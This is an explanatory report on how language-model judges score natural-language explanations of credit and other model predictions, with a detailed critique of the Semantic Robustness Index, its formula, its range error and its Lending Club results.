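# Scoring machine-generated explanations with language models: plausibility, stability, consistency and the Semantic Robustness Index

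## Explanations of predictions and the models that grade them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a model produced a particular output. Many of its methods return a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Researchers now use large language models to turn these lists into prose, and other language models to grade the prose. The grades help developers compare systems and withhold bad explanations from customers. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) proposed the Semantic Robustness Index for credit models under attack. The grades in this index are meant to show whether a model's stated reasons remain stable when someone tampers with its inputs.

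Credit is a common test case, partly because lenders often have to give reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that two US federal statutes set requirements for the notices lenders send after an unfavourable decision. The European Union's AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk and gives the people affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

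### One denied loan

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that an applicant is a bad credit risk, and treated any estimate of 25% or more as a denial. For one applicant, who had asked for 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months, the model estimated a 70% risk, which counted as a denial.

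The 70% figure comes without a reason, and nobody can work one out by reading hundreds of pooled trees. The usual remedy is an attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature (each item of information about the applicant) moved the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used method for computing attributions.

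A toy version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the model used only two features, the length of the loan and the balance of the checking account. Averaged over all applicants, the predicted risk is 30%. Fill in this applicant's loan length, while letting the balance range over the values other people have, and the average prediction rises to 50%. Fill in the balance alone and it rises to 40%. With both filled in it is 70%. The two features together account for a rise of 40 points, but the share that belongs to each depends on which one goes in first:

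| Order | Loan length adds | Balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Length first, then balance | 20 points | 20 points |
| Balance first, then length | 30 points | 10 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 25 points | 15 points |

SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all the orders. These values always add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction, here 25 + 15 = 40. The number of orders grows very fast with the number of features. The German credit model used 17 features, which can go in more than 300 trillion orders, so software samples some of the orders or uses a faster algorithm that works for tree models.

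Averaging hides interactions between features. In the toy case the two features added 20 and 10 points on their own but 40 together, because a long loan is worse for someone with little money in the bank. SHAP splits the extra 10 points evenly, and the final values of 25 and 15 don't show that the features interacted. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* gives a real example from a model of survival on the Titanic. For one passenger, the contributions of fare and ticket class change sign depending on the order, so the chapter advises caution in reading their averages. SHAP's results also depend on which people are included in "the values other people have". If only approved applicants were included, the starting point would probably be lower than 30%, and the attributions would change. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues,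 2025) lists the choice of this baseline among SHAP's limitations, along with the amount of computation it needs.

For the real applicant, the three features with the largest SHAP values were the loan length, the checking balance (between 0 and 200 marks) and the credit history. The first two pushed the prediction towards denial, and the credit history pushed it towards approval. A loan applicant cannot be expected to know what a value such as +0.135 means, so Van den Bulck and colleagues had a language model, claude-sonnet-4-6, write the explanation. The prompt contained a description of the data, a note on how to read SHAP values, the applicant's details alongside the averages for accepted applicants, the 70% and the 25%, and the top three features with their values. It asked for at most 250 words for a non-technical reader, without SHAP numbers, and with advice on what to do next.

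In this report, a rationale is any explanation of a prediction in ordinary language. The resulting rationale gives the 48-month term as the strongest reason for the refusal, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and the low balance as the second strongest. According to the rationale, the credit history, which is labelled "critical" in the data, counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

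The attribution shows that the "critical" history lowered the predicted risk, which is an odd thing to tell someone. Two other values in this dataset also sound bad but lowered the predicted risk. A smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, never described these three values correctly, while claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so in 80 to 94% of cases. A letter that listed the critical history among the grounds for refusal would read more naturally than the accurate one, so anyone who grades such letters by how sensible they sound risks preferring the inaccurate letter.

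The last step is to grade the rationale. Van den Bulck and colleagues used an answer key. A language model from a different provider, which did not see the correct answers, extracted the features the rationale named, their order, their values and their directions. A program then compared these with the answer key. The loan rationale scored 100% on values, directions and order. A judge is a language model that scores a text against stated criteria, with no separate extraction and comparison. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built one from GPT-4o in *Explingo*. It scores completeness as 0 if a feature is missing, 1 if every feature is there but a value or a direction is missing, and 2 if nothing is missing. The loan rationale should score 2 on this scale.

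### Three kinds of rationale

A rationale can be checked against different things depending on the information its writer had. In the loan letter, the language model narrated an attribution by putting existing numbers into words. Such wording can vary a good deal. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show two write-ups of the same SHAP values for a 22-year-old whom a model rated a good risk. The plain description lists each feature with its number, starting with the loan amount at +0.13. The narrative version explains that the amount counted against the applicant and that age and other factors outweighed it. Both fit the attribution, but a reader of the description could easily think the plus sign means that the amount helped. The simplest narration needs no language model. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial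 Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, inserts feature names and SHAP values into a fixed sentence and uses a language model only for scoring.

Mistakes in a narration are easy to define because the attribution exists apart from the text. But the narration also inherits any fault in the attribution. In *How good is my story*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) state openly that they assume the SHAP table is right about the model, since otherwise agreement with the table would not amount to agreement with the model.

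In a self-explanation, the model that made the prediction also writes the reasons. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models estimated credit risk directly and then stated whether each feature had counted for the applicant, counted against the applicant, or made no difference. The experimenters treated each answer as an "unverified rationale". They computed SHAP values for the language model's own predictions and took any divergence between those values and the stated reasons as a warning sign. The same doubt applies to chain-of-thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, because a model can produce sensible steps that had little to do with its answer.

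The remaining kind is a justification that a language model writes for another system's decision, given the case, the outcome and perhaps the rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models in this position. In one case, a family had applied for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit, and it also owned a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. One model, Gemma-4-12B, had the rules and the application in its prompt but explained the refusal by the assets alone. That reason is true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

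In some of those tests, the models saw only the request and the decision, and had to supply the rules from general knowledge. Language models face the same problem when they explain a credit model's predictions without being given feature attributions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* reports that language models that had to work out which features mattered generally agreed poorly with SHAP and with the weights of a logistic regression. Their explanations in that situation are closer to informed guesses about lending than to accounts of a particular model.

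### What a judge receives

A judge's prompt normally contains the text to be scored, a criterion such as accuracy or fluency, and a scale, ideally with a line on what each point means. It may also include material to check the text against, such as the SHAP values or a reference answer written by a person. The judge returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with a short explanation.

Small choices in the wording of the judge's prompt affect its scores. Zytek and colleagues first asked the judge only how accurate the information was, and compared its answers with human labels on 50 rationales, some of which contained deliberate errors. The judge marked down correct rationales that left out some values, and it often missed a reversed direction when the numbers were right. Explicit instructions on both points, and a request to reason step by step, brought agreement with the human labels to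 96%. The judge also mistakenly scored as inaccurate a set of rationales that used phrases like "the larger file size", probably because its prompt did not show what sizes were normal. A judge that saw only the three SHAP values would have the same difficulty checking the loan rationale's remark about an 18-month average.

Most judging takes one of three formats. In a rating, the judge scores one text on a scale. Ratings are easy to average and to track over time, but a score means little without its scale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) collected the instructions that several research teams had given judges for rating the fluency of a summary, and found scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100.

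In a comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts, which avoids having to define what a score of 7 means. However, the result only gives their order, so one of two bad rationales still wins. A judge can also rank a longer list this way, or rate how similar two texts are, which is how judges tend to assess stability.

In a yes-or-no check, the judge decides whether a text has one definite property. This format leaves the least room for interpretation, so the result depends almost entirely on the question. Arunkumar V put two questions to judges about explanations of denied requests. When asked whether the cited reasons were correct, judges passed nearly every explanation. But when a strong judge was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it identified the ones that would fail.

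### Tools for comparing texts and scores

Five technical tools recur in research on this subject. Two of them compare texts.

A *sentence embedding* is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity treats two lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows.

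*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The 48-month term raised the risk" contradicts "the length of the loan counted in the applicant's favour", but an embedding might place the two sentences close together because they share a topic.

The other three are statistics about scores. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. In *Explingo*, people marked 34 of the 50 rationales accurate, so a judge that always answered "accurate" would have agreed with them 68% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0. The actual judge disagreed with them on two items, which gives 96% agreement and a kappa of about 0.91.

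*Krippendorff's alpha* works the same way, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also handles more than two raters, missing scores and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, confusing a 4 with a 5 counts as a smaller error than confusing a 1 with a 5. Arunkumar V reports that a person and a language model, each listing the facts cited in 200 explanations, agreed with an alpha of 0.83.

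*AUROC* measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the target group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The random forest that refused the loan had an AUROC of 0.783 on new applicants, so given one bad risk and one good one, it would rank the bad one as riskier about 78% of the time. AUROC can also measure how well a check on explanations predicts their usefulness. In Arunkumar V's study, the check was whether an explanation cited a true reason, and the outcome was whether acting on the explanation could work. Among the small open models, the AUROC was 0.93 when a denial had a single reason and 0.49 when it had several.

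### Why use a judge

User studies can test whether an explanation is good, but Cedro and Martens point out that they take a lot of resources and are hard to reproduce across datasets. A panel of readers also cannot check each letter in the seconds before it goes out. A language model can, and Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any rationale that scores below a threshold and showing the customer a chart instead. They spent $8.44 to write and grade 2,197 rationales, or about 0.38 cents each.

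Older automatic measures are also cheap to run, but many of them, such as BLEU and METEOR from machine translation, score a text by its overlap with a human-written reference answer. A language model judge can score an explanation without a reference answer, which rarely exists for a particular model's refusal of a particular loan.

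## The Semantic Robustness Index: formula and reported results

An attack on a credit model makes small changes to an application so that the model's prediction goes wrong. The Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) compares the explanations of an application before and after the attack. A high value means the two explanations give much the same reasons. Baviskar, an independent researcher, described the index in two papers in December 2025 and changed its definition between them.

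### The first description

In the first paper, Baviskar attacked a small neural network that scored credit and fraud cases. A language model then scored the explanations of the clean and attacked cases for plausibility, stability and internal consistency. These scores are used to calculate an index that runs from 0 to 1.

Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to its reader, so a judge can rate it from one explanation. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a judge needs two explanations to compare. Internal consistency means that an explanation does not contradict itself, the prediction or explanations of related cases. When reporting results, however, Baviskar describes internal consistency as agreement between the clean and the attacked explanation, which is hard to distinguish from stability, so the index may have counted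 one property twice.

The first paper contains no formula for combining the scores and no values of the index. Baviskar reports only that the index fell under both kinds of attack. The fall could be from 0.95 to 0.90 or from 0.95 to 0.30, so nobody can check the result or compare another model with it. Baviskar also compared the SHAP values directly, using measures such as cosine similarity and rank correlation, but did not include these measurements in the index.

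### The formula in the second paper

Baviskar posted the second paper on 22 December 2025. It defines SRI as the average of a cosine similarity, a rank correlation and a judge's consistency score. The index now includes the SHAP comparisons and no longer includes plausibility, so an absurd explanation can get a perfect score if the attack doesn't change it.

Write a₁, a₂, … for the SHAP values of the clean application and b₁, b₂, … for those of the attacked one, with one number per feature. The cosine similarity is then

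cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The numerator is large when the features that mattered most before the attack still matter most, and in the same direction. Dividing by the magnitudes of the two lists means that only the proportions among their values count. If an attack doubled every SHAP value, the prediction could change a lot, but the cosine would still be 1.

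For the rank correlation, known as Spearman's, the program sorts the features by importance before and after the attack. With d features, and D₁, D₂, … for the number of places each one moves,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (D₁² + D₂² + …) / (d × (d² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when it reverses completely. It counts every place in the order equally. In a model with 17 features, like the German credit model, swapping the two most important features lowers it from 1 to 0.998, and swapping the two least important ones has the same effect. Only the first swap changes the letter a refused applicant receives, because it changes the main reason given.

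Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, object that Euclidean and cosine distance treat all features as equally important. This objection applies more to rank correlation than to cosine similarity, because large SHAP values dominate the cosine.

Baviskar also does not say whether "importance" means the signed SHAP value or only its size. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same formula and ranks features by size. Suppose four features have SHAP values of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and an attack changes the 0.30 to −0.30, so that a reason for refusal becomes a reason for approval. Ranking by size leaves the order unchanged and gives a rank correlation of 1, while ranking by signed value moves the second feature to last place and gives a correlation of 0.4, which makes SRI 0.2 lower.

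A template turns each list of SHAP values into a sentence that begins "High risk due to:" and names features with their values in brackets. The judge reads the sentences for the clean and attacked applications and scores their consistency between 0 and 1. The template produces different sentences only when the SHAP values differ, whereas a language model might word the same reasons differently each time. But the template gives the judge little to read beyond names and numbers.

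The paper's example of the template has only positive values, and Baviskar does not explain how the template handles a feature that lowered the risk, as the "critical" credit history did for the German applicant. A judge could easily misread a sentence that begins "High risk due to" and then lists a negative number.

The index gives the scores equal weight:

SRI = (cosine + rank correlation + judge's score) / 3

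Baviskar attaches a response to each of several levels:

| SRI | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Closer monitoring |
| Below 0.65 | Manual review |
| Below 0.50 | Quarantine of the model |

The paper does not derive these levels. Each component counts for a third, so a judge's score of 0 with a perfect cosine and a perfect rank correlation gives an SRI of 0.67. A low score from the judge alone can therefore trigger monitoring but not a manual review.

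### A worked example

Baviskar describes a typical case of drift, in which an attack shifts the explanation's emphasis from the debt-to-income ratio and credit score to employment length and loan amount. The paper has no SHAP values for this case, so the values below are invented.

| Feature | SHAP before | SHAP after | Rank before | Rank after | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
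| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Credit score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Employment length | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Loan amount | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They total 0.85 before the attack and 0.95 after it, so the prediction changed only slightly, but the ranking of the features almost reversed.

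For the cosine, the products of the paired values are 0.060, 0.060, 0.035 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.1675. The vector lengths of the two lists are 0.512 and 0.497, and dividing 0.1675 by the product of these lengths gives 0.66. That is fairly high for two explanations with different emphasis, partly because every value in the table is positive. When each feature has the same sign in both lists, the cosine cannot fall below 0, however much the emphasis changes.

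For the rank correlation, the squared differences add up to 18. With four features, the formula gives 1 − 6 × 18 / (4 × 15), which is −0.8.

The judge would read one sentence that starts with the debt-to-income ratio (+0.40) and another that starts with employment length (+0.35). If it scores their consistency at 0.4, SRI is (0.66 − 0.80 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.09, far below the quarantine threshold.

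### The range of the index

Baviskar states that SRI lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows negative values. In the worked example, a judge's score of 0.1 instead of 0.4 would lower SRI to about −0.01. The lowest possible value is about −0.67, when the cosine and the rank correlation are both −1 and the judge's score is 0. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) uses the cosine between SHAP values as a stability score and correctly gives its range as −1 to 1. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* correctly gives the same range for Spearman's rank correlation.

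The error is easy to correct, but different corrections give different results. One is to replace negative components with 0, which raises the SRI of the worked example from 0.09 to 0.35. Another is to rescale the cosine and the rank correlation so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, which raises the SRI to 0.44. Both values still lead to quarantine, but in milder cases the choice of correction can affect whether there is an alert.

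Văduva and colleagues avoided the problem in their own index of explanation stability, which they tested on credit risk, customer churn and staff turnover. They add random noise to a case to imitate ordinary errors in business data, then measure how far each SHAP value moves. The most important feature's movement gets the most weight, and lower-ranked features get progressively less. They divide the weighted movement by the weighted size of the original SHAP values, subtract the result from 1, and replace anything negative with 0, which keeps the index between 0 and 1.

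Their formula gives 0.27 for the single pair of lists in the worked example. The debt-to-income ratio alone accounts for more than half of the weighted movement, because it ranked first and lost 0.25. Unlike SRI, this index would also be affected by an attack that doubled every SHAP value. It would fall to 0, because the movement would equal the original size.

### The Lending Club experiment

Baviskar tested the second version of SRI on 2014 and 2015 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. Baviskar divided the loans by the VIX, an index of how much volatility traders expect in the US stock market. Periods with a VIX below 15 counted as calm and periods above 20 as stress. Dropping the loans in between left 166,027 calm loans and 100,976 stress loans.

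"Stress" here means high expected stock market volatility, as measured by the VIX, not a recession. The share of loans that defaulted was nearly the same in the two test sets, at 17.4% in calm periods and 18.2% in stress periods. Baviskar acknowledges that the VIX measures only one aspect of economic stress and that unemployment or interest rates might give different results.

Baviskar trained a separate model for each period using LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both models used the same settings. Baviskar then attacked 2,000 test cases from each period.

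The attack, projected gradient descent, works in small steps. At each step, the program estimates how the model's error would change if each feature rose slightly, and then nudges every feature in the direction that makes the error larger. If a feature has moved too far from its original value, the program pulls it back to the limit. Here the limit, or attack budget, was 0.1 for each feature, and the attack took 10 steps. The program calculated SHAP values before and after the attack and combined the comparisons into SRI:

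| Measure | Calm periods | Stress periods |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Judge's score | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| SRI | 0.90 | 0.68 |

SRI was 0.22 lower under stress, a drop of 24.4%. Rank correlation fell the most, by 0.25. Baviskar reads the drop in SRI as a possible early warning that predictions are about to fail.

An SRI of 0.68 is below the monitoring level of 0.75 but above the manual review level of 0.65. Baviskar applies these levels loosely, listing manual review of high-stakes decisions among the measures this result would trigger. The alert also depends on the error in the range, because rescaling the cosine and the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1 raises the SRI in stress to 0.785, which is above the monitoring level.

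The gap between the calm and stress figures may not be due to the economy. The figures come from two models trained on different loans, with fewer loans for the stress model, and that alone could make their explanations differ in stability. One way to check would be to split the calm loans in half at random, train a model on each half and compare their SRI values. If those values also differed by 0.2, the gap between calm and stress would be little evidence of an economic effect.

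Training many models would show how large such differences usually are. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes 100 models of credit card default, trained from different random starting points, and measures how well their rankings of the features agree.

The attack itself is also open to doubt, because Baviskar's program estimated the effect of each feature by raising it by 0.0001. A model made of decision trees works with thresholds, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain figure, so its prediction can change only when a feature crosses a threshold. For most features, a change of 0.0001 crosses none, and the estimated effect is zero even if a slightly larger change would alter the prediction a great deal.

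Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that this can make an attack on boosted trees almost useless. They attacked a phishing-website detector built with XGBoost, a program similar to LightGBM. An attack that estimated effects from tiny changes lowered the model's accuracy, averaged over a range of attack budgets, from 0.981 to only 0.980. An attack that searched at random within the same limits lowered it to 0.362. The first attack still shifted the SHAP values considerably, even though it hardly ever changed a prediction.

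Baviskar's attack did make the predictions worse, so it was stronger than that. But an SRI of 0.90 measures how well the explanations held up against this particular attack, and a better attack might have given a different figure for either period.

### Three scores from the same SHAP values

The cosine, the rank correlation and the judge's score all fell from calm to stress. All three are based on the same two lists of SHAP values. The cosine compares the values, the rank correlation compares their order, and the judge compares sentences that a template made from them. Baviskar nevertheless treats them as independent measures of explanation drift and takes their agreement as a reason for greater confidence in the result.

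If the SHAP values are misleading, all the scores are misleading too. For instance, a poorly chosen baseline could make the attributions vary more in stress periods than in calm ones. The cosine, the rank correlation and the judge's score would then probably fall together, and their agreement would look like confirmation even though a single error caused it.

In the worked example, the cosine was 0.66 and the rank correlation was −0.8, so the two scores can respond very differently to the same change. When both fall, the proportions of the SHAP values and their order have both changed. Neither score measures whether the SHAP values describe the model correctly.

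The judge could in principle add information that the cosine and the rank correlation miss, because it can use the meaning of the feature names. If an attack shifted weight from an applicant's income to the debt-to-income ratio, both measures would fall because they treat the two features as unrelated. A judge might score the explanations as largely consistent because both features concern the applicant's ability to repay. Such disagreements would be the best evidence that the judge is worth including, but Baviskar reports none.

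A table of case-level correlations between the components would show how much they overlap. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published one for a similar index in *RobustExplain*. They had language models explain product recommendations, then added noise to the shoppers' histories and had the models explain the same recommendations again. Their index combines the similarity of the two explanations in vocabulary, keywords, phrasing and length.

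Vocabulary and keywords had a correlation of 0.72, so those measures overlapped a good deal. Phrasing and length had a correlation of only 0.24, so length added mostly separate information, but a similar length is weak evidence that an explanation has kept its content. Baviskar had up to 2,000 pairs of explanations per period and could have made the same calculation for SRI. The published averages alone do not show whether the cases with a low cosine also got low scores from the judge.

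### Missing details and the author's caution

The second paper does not name the language model used as the judge, and it describes the prompt without printing it in full. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can both affect the scores. The judge that Zytek and colleagues built needed explicit instructions before it agreed well with people. A judge comparing two sentences full of SHAP values needs similar guidance on, for instance, whether a change from +0.40 to +0.35 counts as an inconsistency and whether the order of the features matters more than their values.

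There is also no comparison with human ratings, so it is unclear whether a credit officer would agree that the explanations deserve 0.88 for consistency in calm periods and 0.67 in periods of stress. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) is an example of fuller reporting. It used a single judge with fixed settings to rate explanations from SHAP and four other methods on a scale of 1 to 7, and it includes the prompt template in an appendix and comes with released code. It also collected human ratings, which had a rank correlation of 0.693 with the judge's. This correlation gives readers some evidence of how well the judge rates the general quality of explanations, but little evidence of how well a judge detects drift between two of them.

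Baviskar also does not report repeated runs of the judge. This matters because the result in stress is close to an alert level. If the judge had been slightly stricter and averaged 0.57 instead of 0.67, the unrounded SRI would have been just under the level for manual review, although it would have rounded to 0.65. It would also help to know how the judge scores two identical sentences. If it gives them 0.9, then 0.88 in calm periods means almost perfect stability.

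Baviskar reports the SRI values without confidence intervals. The paper says the greater fall in AUROC under stress was consistent across several runs, but gives no spread for those runs and does not mention any for SRI.

Rajhans and Khawarey measured explanation stability with an index, also on a scale from 0 to 1, that summarises how SHAP values drift as an attack grows stronger. They repeated their experiments five times with different random seeds. On the phishing data, a random forest scored higher than XGBoost by 0.125 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.087 across the five runs. On a dataset of network traffic, the average difference was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.082, and the random forest scored higher in only three of the five runs. These figures cannot serve as error bars for Baviskar's results because the index differs from SRI, but they show that a difference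 between two models in a single run can be mostly noise.

Baviskar describes the SRI results as exploratory and warns that scoring by prompt introduces its own assumptions and possible biases. The paper presents SRI as a supplementary signal that can identify cases for a person to review, and advises against using it as the sole basis for a decision. That advice seems to conflict with the lowest alert level, at which an SRI below 0.50 is enough to quarantine a model.

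## Plausibility: what is rated and how closely judges match people

Baviskar dropped plausibility from the second version of the Semantic Robustness Index, but many other projects still ask judges to rate something similar, under names such as clarity, helpfulness or trustworthiness.

### A relation between an explanation and a reader

Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so a plausibility score means little unless the intended reader is specified. The accurate letter to the German loan applicant says that a "critical" credit history counted in their favour. The applicant will probably find that hard to believe, while an analyst who has seen the same pattern in hundreds of files may not.

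Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues prompt a language model to rate each explanation in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The model rates eight criteria, such as clarity and actionability. Because the same model plays every role, differences between the ratings reflect its predictions of what managers or end users would think, which can be confirmed only by asking real managers and end users.

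A reader can accept a decision but reject the reasons given for it. Someone may agree that a loan is too risky but find "the applicant has a short surname" an absurd reason to refuse it. Judges may confuse these two assessments. The GPT-4o grader built by Zytek and colleagues gave an accuracy score of 0 to a narrative which correctly reported that, according to the SHAP values, broad gills and a lack of odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. The researchers speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have checked the claim against general knowledge about mushrooms instead of the SHAP values. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that a convincing explanation can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer.

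Fluency is also separate from plausibility. A common automatic proxy for fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each next word easy to predict. Cedro and Martens show that tautological text with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on standard measures of this kind. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extract the assumption behind each stated reason and compute the perplexity of that assumption alone. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so the measure partly reflects content, but a surprising but true assumption would probably score badly as well.

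An explanation's usefulness depends on what happens when the reader acts on it. Arunkumar V examined 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason for a refusal. In 37% of these cases, changing the facts cited could not have reversed the decision. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that plausibility still matters, because people will ignore a useful explanation that they dislike. It also argues that the dimensions of quality can vary independently, so no single score captures them all.

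### Restated verdicts and expert readers

The explanation "We refused the loan because the applicant is a bad credit risk" is fluent and agrees with the decision, but it contains no reason. A reader asked only whether it makes sense might well say yes.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed how badly automatic measures can handle this case. Many score a rationale by how much it helps another model to recover the answer, and stating the answer helps most. One of their questions was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale gave the facts that he is a person and that people can ride horses. An empty rationale was just "The answer is True". The table compares an older measure, RQ, with RORA, which finds the words that give the answer away and trains its scoring model to ignore them.

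| Rationale | RQ | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.406 | 0.119 |
| Question reworded as a statement | 0.376 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | 0.038 |

RQ scored the bare answer about three times as high as the facts. Yet it ranked four language models in the same order as human raters did when Jiang and colleagues compared the models' rationales. A measure can match human ratings on ordinary explanations and still give a high score to an empty one, which is a good reason to include explanations that only restate the verdict in any test of a judge.

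An explanation can also convince a layperson and look wrong to an expert. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked language models about passages from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In Malayevy v. Russia, a case about a flat and an eviction, Gemma-2 wrote that the passages described a property dispute, not an interference with private or family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Many people would accept that explanation, but a human rights lawyer would object that Article 8 also protects the home, and the Court did find a violation. An average of lay and expert ratings would represent neither group's view, so the two scores should be kept separate.

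### Overlap with marked words, and rating scales

Before they used language models as judges, researchers often measured plausibility by overlap. A person marked the words in a document that justified a decision, a program marked the words that mattered to a model, and the researchers counted the matches. Suppose a lawyer marks 40 words, the program marks 50, and 20 of those words are the same. The program's precision is 20/50 = 0.40 and its recall is 20/40 = 0.50. The usual summary is F1, a kind of average that is low if either number is low. Here F1 is 0.44.

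This calculation is reproducible, but it works only for explanations that consist of extracted words, and it treats all words alike. A program that marks every word of "the applicant was not notified" except "not" loses one word of overlap but reverses the meaning. People may also justify the same decision with different passages, so a good explanation can get a low score.

A rating scale can handle any text, but the wording has to do the work that the marked words did before. The scales below are invented for a loan refusal letter:

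| | Vague scale | Specified scale |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Not stated | An applicant with no experience of lending |
| Question | How plausible is this explanation? | Would the stated reasons, if true, justify a refusal? |
| Lowest score | 1 = not plausible | 0 = no reason beyond the refusal itself |
| Middle score | 2 to 4, undefined | 1 = a reason, but no clear link to repaying the loan |
| Highest score | 5 = very plausible | 2 = a main reason with a clear link to repaying the loan |
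| To ignore | Not stated | Style, length, and whether the refusal was right |

On the specified scale, a restated verdict scores 0, however well it reads.

Zytek and colleagues had to refine their prompts for completeness and fluency by trial and error, as they did for accuracy. They first asked GPT-4o how completely a narrative described the SHAP explanation. It detected missing values but often missed features that were left out altogether. Making it list and check the features one by one fixed most of these errors. For fluency, they first asked how well a narrative matched the style of some examples, but the grades depended too much on the topic, so they added an instruction to ignore it. They also dropped a grade for "accurate but misleading" because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently.

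The final grader reached 96% agreement with human labels for both accuracy and completeness. This figure is probably too high, because Zytek and colleagues adjusted the prompts on the same 50 pairs per criterion that they used to measure agreement. The grader sometimes failed completely on narratives outside those pairs. One set of narratives about PDF files averaged 0 out of 4 for accuracy in the two best settings, apparently because of the comparative phrases that the grader could not check. Both criteria also assess whether a narrative matches a table of numbers, which is easier to judge than whether it would convince a reader.

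### How closely judges match people

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of judges on qualities closer to plausibility. It used 300 explanations written by people, 100 each about logical inference, false political claims and implicit hate speech. Trained research assistants rated how informative and how clear each explanation was on a scale of 1 to 7, with three ratings per explanation. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.721, compared with only 0.139 in an earlier attempt with online crowd workers. Ratings from untrained people can therefore be a poor standard.

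ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) rated the same explanations. Its ratings correlated with the assistants' ratings at 0.636 to 0.888, depending on the topic and criterion. Huang and colleagues also grouped the scores into coarser levels and again used F1 to measure how well the labels matched. The last columns of the table come from their comparison with a baseline that always picks the most common label.

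| Levels on the scale | ChatGPT's F1 | Baseline's F1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.24 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performs well only on coarse scales. It did well on them partly because most of the explanations were good, so a judge that called everything good would also have done well. On the two-level scale for the clarity of hate speech explanations, the baseline scored 0.96 and ChatGPT 0.95. ChatGPT's advantage over the baseline was greatest on the seven-level scale, where its typical error was at most one point. A fine scale therefore carries some information when averaged over many explanations, but a difference between a 5 and a 6 on a single letter does not mean much.

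The difficulty remained in pairwise comparisons. The assistants' F1 was 4.63 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's for choosing the more informative explanation, but 3.06 points lower for choosing the clearer one. ChatGPT did particularly badly on informativeness when the two explanations were close in quality.

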